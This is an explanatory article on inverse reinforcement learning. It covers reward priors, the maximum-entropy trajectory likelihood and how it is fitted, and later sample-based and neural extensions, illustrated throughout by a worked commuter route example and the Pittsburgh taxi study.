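# Inferring rewards from behaviour: maximum-entropy and related models of the expert, and the prior over intentions

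## What is inferred, from what, and why a prior is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, which is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The observed agent is called the "expert" or "demonstrator" even if it makes mistakes, like a driver who sometimes misses her exit.

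Inferring the reward is more useful than copying the behaviour when a robot faces situations the expert never demonstrated. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. If it has only learned the expert's turns, it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that nobody demonstrated.

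Economists infer rewards for a similar reason. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, and one of their examples is the Danish tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past data cannot directly show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. Rawat and Rust also describe a large-scale project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and they report a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality.

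Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a likelihood and a prior in addition to the data. The likelihood gives the probability of each behaviour under a given reward. The prior gives the plausibility of each reward before observing the behaviour.

### Decisions, values and features

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a starting distribution $p_0(s)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

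A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy, the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, with probability

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The product combines the probabilities of the agent's choices, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, with the probabilities of the environment's transitions, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Only the choices carry information about what the agent wants.

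Discounting shrinks rewards that arrive late: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps off is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

and the Q-function is the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

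$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value function $V^*$ and Q-function $Q^*$ satisfy $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, so choosing the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state is optimal. Most models of the expert start from a quantity like $Q^*$ because it gives each action a single number that includes its long-term consequences.

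A reward function with a separate entry for every state and action has far too many unknowns for most data sets. The common simplification is to describe each state and action by a short list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the length of a road segment or the number of left turns, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

IRL estimates the weights $\theta$, which are the reward parameters. A trajectory's feature counts are the sums of each feature along it. The average of these counts under a policy, discounted if rewards are discounted, is the policy's feature expectation $\mu(\pi)$. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value from the start is $\theta^\top \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every $\theta$.

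### A commuter with three routes

A small example illustrates these definitions. Each morning a commuter leaves home and takes either the bridge or the ring road. The bridge leads straight to work. The ring road later forks into a north route and a south route, both of which also lead to work. The commuter therefore has a choice in two states, home and the fork, and there are three complete routes. Only the commuter's choices are random, and there is no discounting.

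The single feature is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the two ring-road routes, so the bridge has reward $\theta$ and each ring-road route has reward 0. A positive $\theta$ means that the commuter prefers the bridge, for whatever reason. Setting the ring-road rewards to 0 is a convention. Every trip uses exactly one route, so adding 5 to all three rewards would not change how the routes compare.

Over 10 trips, the commuter takes the bridge 8 times. The average feature count is 0.8, regardless of how the other two trips were split between north and south. What is $\theta$?

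The example includes a fork so that the commuter has two options at home but three routes to work. Models of the expert differ in which of these numbers matters. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a map of the same shape to show this difference.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

Take the strictest reading of the problem, the one in which the expert behaves optimally. This is where the subject began: Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed optimal behaviour and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. With linear features, $\theta$ belongs to that set if the expert's policy $\pi_E$ does at least as well as any other:

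$$\theta^\top \mu(\pi_E) \ge \theta^\top \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

If $\theta = 0$, both sides of the inequality are zero whatever the policies are, so it holds. The all-zero reward therefore makes every behaviour optimal. It is consistent with a commuter who takes the bridge, one who avoids it, and one who drives in circles. Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of reward weights ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, and give all zeroes as their example.

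Banning the all-zero reward by hand would not help much, because if $\theta$ passes the test, so does every positive multiple of it. Rewards of quite different kinds can pass too. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of a small MDP in which one action from a state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The expert's policy keeps returning to $s_1$. The reward may be at $s_1$, or it may be at $s_2$ or $s_3$, which the expert has a chance of reaching from $s_1$. Ramachandran and Amir count at least three reasonable kinds of reward function for this policy.

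How much should this worry anyone? It depends on which rewards are in contention. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between rewards, such as scale, never change the optimal policy, so one can ignore them. Others do change it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Those are the dangerous ones, because the whole reason for wanting a reward was to predict or plan in situations the expert did not demonstrate. (There are formal results on exactly which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart, and newer work such as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on them.)

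The commuter shows a further problem with strict optimality. The only optimal policy is to take the bridge every day if $\theta$ is positive, and never to take it if $\theta$ is negative. Mixing the two routes is optimal only when $\theta = 0$. So if a commuter crosses the bridge on 8 mornings out of 10, requiring optimality rules out every reward except the useless one, $\theta = 0$, and discards what looks like decent evidence that the commuter likes the bridge.

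Rawat and Rust note that the optimal policy in an MDP is generically deterministic, while the policies researchers estimate from real data nearly always look random. There are two standard explanations. Economists usually suppose that the demonstrator knows something the observer doesn't, for example that the radio reported an accident on the bridge on two mornings. The demonstrator may also make mistakes, which is how Gleave and Toyer describe the randomness in maximum-causal-entropy models. On either account, the link between reward and behaviour is probabilistic, so the observer asks how probable the behaviour is under each reward instead of which rewards make it optimal.

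### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the demonstrations $D$ given reward parameters $\theta$. Computing it requires a model of how the expert acts, and such models usually rest on strong assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir, for instance, assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. These assumptions let them multiply the probabilities of the separate observations. For the commuter, a fixed policy would mean choosing the tenth trip in the same way as the first, with no learning about traffic in between.

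With a likelihood, data can count against the all-zero reward even without a prior. Under strict optimality, that reward was compatible with any behaviour, so nothing could be evidence against it. In the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities. The all-zero reward therefore predicts that the commuter is equally likely to take each of the three routes, and 8 bridge trips out of 10 are evidence against it.

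The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over reward parameters before the behaviour comes in. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over reward parameters after it:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator $p(D)$, the evidence, is the same for every $\theta$. It only makes the probabilities sum to one and can generally be ignored (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*).

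For two candidate rewards, A and B, Bayes' theorem gives posterior odds equal to the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose the demonstrations are six times as probable under A as under B. Someone who began with even odds ends at 6 to 1 for A, a probability of about 0.86. Someone who began at 12 to 1 against A ends at 2 to 1 against it, a probability of about 0.33. They saw the same behaviour and used the same model of the expert, so they disagree about what the expert wants only because their priors differ. More data would bring their probabilities closer together, provided that the data keep favouring A.

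But if A and B give the same probabilities to everything the expert could do in the recorded situations, the ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many demonstrations there are. Suppose, in the commuter example, that the bridge is also the only route past a certain bakery, and that the reward has one weight for the bridge and another for the bakery. Every trip over the bridge collects both, so the data bear only on the sum of the two weights, and the prior alone determines how a given sum is split between them. The split doesn't affect forecasts of the commuter's route while the bakery stays where it is, but it does if the bakery moves to the ring road.

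This is the main reason IRL needs a prior, and a method that leaves it out still makes that choice implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir state that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the algorithm of Ng and Russell, which mentions no prior, gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. Recent methods still depend on the prior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims to recover only a distribution of compatible rewards under the chosen prior and its other modelling assumptions, not a unique true reward from demonstrations alone.

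A posterior is a distribution over rewards, but users often want a single reward. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ under which the demonstrations are most probable, and it uses no prior. The MAP ("maximum a posteriori") estimate is the $\theta$ at which the posterior density is highest. The posterior mean is the average of $\theta$ weighted by posterior probability. The first two coincide under a flat prior that covers the maximum-likelihood value. The mean can be far from both when the posterior is lopsided or has several peaks.

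### Three meanings of "a prior over intentions"

So far the prior has been a distribution over the weights $\theta$. Researchers also put priors on other things, and "prior over intentions" could mean any of three kinds of prior. Each is used to answer a different question, so confusing them leads to misreading much of the literature.

The prior discussed in the last few paragraphs is over reward parameters, or a reward prior for short. For the commuter, it is a curve over the real line that shows how plausible each value of $\theta$, such as $0.5$ or $20$, is before the first trip. Ramachandran and Amir use this prior and assume that the expert's reward function is drawn from a known distribution.

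A prior can also range over a list of possible goals, when the observer already has a reward for each goal but doesn't know which one the expert is pursuing. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments. They made each trip's destination a state where negative rewards stop, and assumed that a driver's weights on road features do not depend on the destination. They could therefore learn one set of weights from many trips, then treat the destination as the unknown. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, tests, among other things, how well such a model infers a taxi's destination from a partly travelled route. The arithmetic is the same as before. Suppose the commuter's car heads for the office on 70 percent of mornings and for the gym on 30 percent, and a start over the bridge is twice as probable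 on an office trip as on a gym trip. Once the car is on the bridge, the odds for the office are $0.7 \times 2$ to $0.3 \times 1$, a probability of about 0.82.

The last prior is over how the demonstrations are grouped by goal, when the observer knows neither the rewards nor which demonstrations belong together. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that each demonstration comes from one of $K$ intentions, each with its own reward function, and tries to learn the reward functions and the assignment jointly. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not fix $K$ in advance, and gives each trajectory a prior probability of belonging to each intention that depends on how the other trajectories are assigned. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) gives every time step its own intention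 index, so the goal can change partway through a trajectory.

The inferred rewards depend on how the commuter's ten trips are grouped by intention. If all ten share one intention, they suggest a moderate liking for the bridge and some noise. But perhaps on two of the mornings the commuter had a child to drop at a school on the ring road. Then there are two intentions, one with a strongly positive $\theta$ and one with a strongly negative $\theta$, and hardly any noise. The likelihood provides some evidence for this grouping, since two intentions can fit the record more closely than one. But two can nearly always fit better than one, and ten could fit perfectly, so a prior over groupings is needed to determine how readily to infer a second intention.

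These kinds of prior overlap a little mathematically. A list of goals with known rewards is a reward prior that puts all its probability on a few points, and a model with several groups needs a reward prior for each group's weights. In practice, they differ in what the analyst must supply. "Reward prior" is the natural name for a distribution over $\theta$, and "intention prior" for a distribution over which intentions, and how many, lie behind the demonstrations.

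The analyst chooses the likelihood first, because it determines what a given value of $\theta$ means. For example, a weight of 2 can imply different proportions of bridge trips under different models of the expert. The analyst can then choose a reward prior, followed by an intention prior if there may be more than one goal. The next step is to compute the posterior and whatever single estimate the user needs. Finally, the analyst varies the likelihood and the priors to see how much the answer changes.

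## Writing the maximum-entropy likelihood of a trajectory

An average of 0.8 bridge crossings per trip summarises the commuter's ten trips. A likelihood must give the probabilities of all three routes for every possible value of $\theta$. Ziebart and colleagues derived such a likelihood from the principle of maximum entropy in 2008, and researchers still use their formula or one derived from it.

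### From feature counts to probabilities

The derivation builds on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 proposal to look for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. With a linear reward, an exact match guarantees the same value. Gammelli and colleagues show that, for any true weight vector of length at most 1, feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of each other give values within $\epsilon$ of each other.

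But many predictions match the same feature counts. Suppose one observer predicts that the commuter takes the bridge on 80 percent of mornings and the north route on the other 20 percent. A second observer predicts 80 percent for the bridge and 10 percent for each ring-road route. Both predictions match the average of 0.8, but the feature counts don't support the first observer's claim that the commuter never goes south.

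The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957, chooses between such predictions. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over paths is

$$H(p) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau),$$

and it is larger the more evenly $p$ spreads its probability. The principle is to take, among all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the highest entropy. With natural logarithms, the first observer's prediction has an entropy of 0.50 and the second's has 0.64, which is the highest possible with 0.8 on the bridge.

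For the general case, write $f(\tau)$ for the feature counts of a path and $\bar f$ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $H(p)$ subject to $\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) = \bar f$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers for the feature counts $\theta$, with one number per feature, and the multiplier for the total probability $\lambda$. The solution is a stationary point of

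$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \bar f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one path and setting the result to zero gives

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \lambda = 0,$$

so $p(\tau) = e^{\lambda - 1} e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}$. The factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is the same for every path, and because the probabilities must sum to one, it has to equal $1/Z(\theta)$ in

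$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta^\top f(\tau')).$$

The sum $Z(\theta)$ is the partition function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$, the exponent $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ is the total reward of the path. So the multipliers, introduced only to make the feature counts match, are the reward weights.

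This derivation assumes a deterministic environment, where an agent can choose any path outright. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to random transitions. They look for the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics, and the result multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions.

The partition function cancels when one compares two paths:

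$$\log\frac{p(\tau_1 \mid \theta)}{p(\tau_2 \mid \theta)} = \theta^\top f(\tau_1) - \theta^\top f(\tau_2).$$

One extra unit of reward therefore makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. Rewards now have a scale, which they lacked under strict optimality, so doubling the weights makes the expert more consistent.

The entropy in maximum-entropy IRL is that of the distribution over paths. It is easy to attribute it to the reward instead, as Gammelli and colleagues do when they describe maximum-entropy approaches as preferring the least committal reward function. No step of the derivation makes one $\theta$ more plausible than another before the data come in. The method specifies a likelihood but no prior over rewards, and fitting it by maximum likelihood is equivalent to using a flat prior.

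### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the value of $\theta$. One way to find it is to solve for the $\theta$ that satisfies the feature constraint. Another is to forget about entropy, treat the formula as a statistical model, and find the maximum-likelihood estimate. These turn out to be the same calculation. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

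$$L(\theta) = \theta^\top \bar f - \log Z(\theta).$$

To differentiate $\log Z$, differentiate the sum inside it and divide by $Z$:

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau f(\tau)\, e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)} = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \theta) f(\tau).$$

This is the average feature count that the model predicts, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \bar f - \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \theta) f(\tau),$$

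the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the expert crosses the bridge more often than the model predicts, the gradient is positive and the weight on the bridge goes up. At the maximum the gradient is zero, and the model's feature counts match the expert's, which was the original constraint. Rawat and Rust confirm the same equivalence for a later version of the method.

For the commuter, the bridge has weight $e^\theta$ and each ring-road route has weight $e^0 = 1$, so the probability of the bridge is $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 2)$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives $e^\theta = 8$, and so $\theta = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. An algorithm that cannot solve the equation directly can climb towards the answer by following the gradient:

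| $\theta$ | Predicted share of bridge trips | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.013 |
| 2.08 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.909 | −0.109 |

At $\theta = \ln 8$ the model gives the bridge a probability of 0.8 and each ring-road route 0.1. The ten trips are then about 99 times as probable as under the all-zero reward. Doubling the weight would raise the bridge's probability to 0.97.

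The log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$, so gradient methods cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum. It is a linear function of $\theta$ minus $\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is convex because its second derivatives form the covariance matrix of the feature counts, and a variance is never negative. Ziebart and colleagues call the problem convex because an optimiser minimises the negative log-likelihood. The argument requires $Z$ to be a sum over a fixed set of paths, each weighted by the exponential of a linear function of $\theta$, which deterministic dynamics guarantee. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation, and they note that the problem is not convex with the full log-likelihood.

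The likelihood has a single peak, but more than one setting of the weights can reach it. In the bakery example, the data constrain only the sum of two weights, so every pair with the best sum fits equally well. The likelihood may also have no maximum at any finite $\theta$. If the commuter had taken the bridge on all ten mornings, the likelihood would keep rising with $\theta$, and only a prior could give a finite estimate.

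Even when the likelihood has a unique finite maximum, a small data set locates it only roughly. At $\theta = \ln 8 \approx 2.1$, the variance of the bridge count is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ per trip, so the standard large-sample approximation gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1.6} \approx 0.79$ for ten trips. The approximation is rough with so few trips, but it is good enough to show that they provide little evidence for a weight of 2.1 over one of 1.5.

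Estimation gets harder as features are added, but only slowly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the features are bounded, a standard bound on the error in the average feature counts grows with the logarithm of the number of features. They contrast this with margin-based methods and models that assign probabilities action by action, whose corresponding techniques scale linearly with that number.

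### Computing expected visits without listing every path

The gradient requires an average over all possible paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. A road with 50 forks in a row, each offering two branches that rejoin before the next fork, has about $10^{15}$ paths. Instead of listing every path, Ziebart and colleagues make two passes through the MDP, one backward from the destination and one forward from the start. This works because the weight of a path is a product of one factor per step, so one calculation for an ending serves every path that has it.

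The backward pass computes $Z_s$, the total weight of all paths from state $s$ to the destination. At the destination it is 1. Everywhere else, if action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$,

$$Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}.$$

The ratio $Z_{s,a}/Z_s$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The forward pass uses these ratios to compute $D_s$, the expected number of visits to each state. It starts with $D = 1$ at the starting state and passes visits along:

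$$D_{s'} = \sum_{(s,a) \to s'} D_s\, \frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}.$$

The expected feature counts are the sum, over all actions, of each action's features multiplied by the expected number of times the agent takes that action.

In the commuter example, $Z = 1$ at work. At the fork, each of the two routes contributes a weight of 1, so $Z = 2$. At home, the bridge contributes $e^\theta = 8$ and the ring road contributes 2, so $Z = 10$. The action probabilities are therefore 0.8 for the bridge and 0.2 for the ring road at home, and one half for each route at the fork. The forward pass then gives one expected visit to home per trip, 0.2 expected visits to the fork, and an expected bridge count of 0.8, as it should be.

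Multiplying the probabilities of the actions along a path gives the same result as the path formula. The ring road followed by the north route has probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which equals $e^0/10$. So in a deterministic environment, an analyst can write the likelihood path by path or action by action. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it action by action and maximises the summed log-probability of the demonstrated actions.

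When a road network has loops, a driver can circle a block any number of times, so the number of paths is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues warn that $Z$ can then fail to converge even if every reward is negative. For example, if a state has two different loops back to itself, each with a reward of $-0.5$, every extra lap multiplies the total weight by $2e^{-0.5} \approx 1.21$, and the sum grows without bound. In practice, their algorithm stops at a large fixed horizon.

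When transitions are random, the two passes no longer give exactly the right visit counts for the path distribution. Snoswell and colleagues prove this with an MDP in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. The 2008 algorithm then calculates the same visit counts whatever the rewards are, although the path formula gives more weight to paths through rewarding states. (The forward step printed in 2008 also has two state indices the wrong way round, which anyone copying it needs to correct.)

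Their exact replacement tracks the total weight of all path beginnings that end in a given state and the total weight of all path endings that start there. The probability of a particular transition at a particular time is the first total for the state it leaves, times the weight of the transition, times the second total for the state it enters, divided by $Z$. With demonstrations of different lengths, the running time would grow with the square of the longest length. Snoswell and colleagues make it linear by adding a dummy state that pads shorter demonstrations to the length of the longest. On an 8-by-8 grid this made the program about 100 times faster. They also recommend storing the logarithms of the weights, since the exponentials of long paths' rewards soon exceed what a computer can represent.

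They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test problem with 16 states and random transitions. Each algorithm learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, and its error was the value lost by following a policy that is optimal for the learned reward instead of the true one. The exact algorithm's average error was 55.2, against 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a revision from 2010. The difference is large, but it comes from a single small environment.

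### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on the Pittsburgh road network described earlier. The demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

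"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes each path by 22 counts: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and on each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. It computes $Z$ over only a limited class of reasonably good paths, which saves time and keeps most loops out of the sum.

Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The comparison included a rule that picks the route with the shortest expected travel time, and maximum margin planning, which searches for weights that make the demonstrated path beat the alternatives by a clear margin. The last model compared was an action-level model, in which the probability of each turn depends on the value of the best route after it.

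| Model | Average distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. The model is only modestly better than the action-level model at predicting the single most likely route, with a lead of 2.6 percentage points in the 90 percent match, or about 190 of the 7,403 trips. The difference in log probability matters more, because inferring rewards depends on the probabilities. A gap of 1.06 makes the typical recorded path almost three times as probable under the maximum-entropy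 model. However, the paper's text describes this measure as an average over training paths, while the caption of its results table refers to withheld paths, so it is hard to know how much of the gap would carry over to new trips.

The researchers converted the fitted weights into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which let them express the penalty for a turn or a mile of local road as extra driving time. Each additional road segment, for example, carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets. The weights were fitted to all 25 drivers pooled together, so they may not match those of any individual driver.

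Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar test on taxis in Porto, with 292,604 road segments and 19,359 trips. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always chooses the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, as did a model with random weights. This seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh results, probably because the two tests used different programs. The Pittsburgh fit used a restricted class of paths, while Snoswell and colleagues implemented the published general algorithm. The Porto result is a reason to distrust the general algorithm, but it supports the maximum-entropy model, which the exact algorithm also uses.

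### Rewards from a neural network

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. A driver may avoid a certain road only during rush hour, an example that Ziebart and colleagues mention as future work. One weight for the road and another for the time of day cannot capture this, because their effects add up. The analyst has to notice the interaction and create a feature for it.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network $g$ that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The parameters $\theta$ are now the weights inside the network. They affect the likelihood only through the rewards, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

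$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \big(\bar\mu(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, g(\phi(s), \theta).$$

Here $\bar\mu(s)$ is how often the expert visited state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often the expert would be expected to visit it under the model. The difference determines which rewards to raise and which to lower, and backpropagation computes the corresponding changes to the network's weights. If $g$ is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is $\phi(s)$, and the formula reduces to observed minus expected feature counts.

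Suppose the commuter's two ring-road trips went one each way, and the current network predicts 0.7 for the bridge and 0.15 for each ring-road route. The error signal is then $+0.1$ for the bridge and $-0.05$ for each ring-road route. Each training iteration computes all the rewards with the network, solves the MDP for a policy, calculates the expected visits, and backpropagates their difference from the expert's visits through the network.

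On simulated benchmarks whose demonstrations included 30 percent random actions, Wulfmeier and colleagues report results comparable to the best existing methods on an established task and better ones on a task with a highly irregular reward. With a multi-layer network, the likelihood is generally not concave in the weights, so a single peak is no longer guaranteed. A flexible network can also fit the same visits with many different rewards, so the inferred reward depends more on the network's design and on any penalty on its weights.

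### Estimating the partition function from samples

Both passes need a list of states and a known model of the transitions. A robot arm has neither, as its joint angles are continuous and the physics of contact may be unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, explain how an algorithm called guided cost learning gets around this. It estimates $Z$ from sampled trajectories. If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $q$ is any distribution that one can sample from and that covers all the trajectories, then

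$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for the fact that $q$ produces some trajectories more often than others.

The commuter example shows why the choice of $q$ matters. At $\theta = \ln 8$, $Z$ is 10. If $q$ picks each route a third of the time, a bridge sample contributes $8 \div \tfrac13 = 24$ and a ring-road sample contributes 3, and the expected contribution is 10. If $q$ picks the bridge only 1 percent of the time, the expected contribution is still 10, but about 37 percent of batches of 100 samples contain no bridge trip, and the estimate from those batches is about 2. If $q$ is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, every sample contributes exactly 10, so one sample is enough to find $Z$.

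That ideal $q$ is the maximum-entropy distribution itself, whose partition function is unknown. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward using the current estimate of $Z$ and training the sampling policy to collect a high reward while keeping its entropy high. This training moves $q$ towards the ideal. Because $q$ may still miss trajectories that the expert favours, the algorithm adds the demonstrations to its samples. It produces both a reward function and a policy trained on it.

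Finn and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. When both kinds are equally common, the best possible discriminator calls a trajectory real with probability $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the density of the real data and $q$ that of the generator. Finn and colleagues put the maximum-entropy formula in the place of $p$:

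$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau)) + q(\tau)}.$$

This method is equivalent to training a GAN in which the generator is the sampling policy and the reward is part of the discriminator. When the discriminator also learns $Z$, its loss is minimised when $Z$ equals the importance-sampling estimate. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, and the generator's loss matches that of the sampling policy. The equivalence holds only if one can compute $q(\tau)$ for any trajectory, which an ordinary GAN does not require.

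### Current practice

In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) want a sample-based method that updates the reward after every new observation, for uses such as tracking an adversary in real time. This is difficult because the logarithm of an average over samples does not split into one term per observation. They replace it with an upper bound, then minimise the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the sampled trajectories, where cost is negative reward. With linear rewards, each update follows the observed feature counts minus the sampled ones, much like the 2008 gradient.

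Minimising an upper bound does not necessarily maximise the likelihood, however. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that the tightness of their bound depends on the cost function and the sampling policy, and they rely on experiments to show that the method works. On MountainCar, a simulated control task, it collected 0.68 of the expert's reward on average over training, against 0.25 for guided cost learning. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 0.803 and the best competitor 0.799, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. Averaging over training favours methods that learn quickly, even if slower ones end up equally good. They also gave every method the same planner, which may not have suited the competitors.

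Other papers still use the original formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same likelihood, partition function and gradient as the 2008 paper, and *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also keeps the linear reward. The fraud study estimates the feature expectations by sampling and alternates between updating the reward and the policy. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the exponential likelihood but uses rewards that depend on distances. Its stated reason for choosing maximum entropy over margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial methods is that the model allows for imperfect experts and random environments.

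When randomness in the environment matters, many researchers now maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and, for linear rewards, again arrives at a convex problem containing the logarithm of a partition function. Rawat and Rust note that path entropy and causal entropy are the same when transitions are deterministic, so the choice between them makes no difference for the commuter's three routes.

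## Choosing another model of how the expert acts

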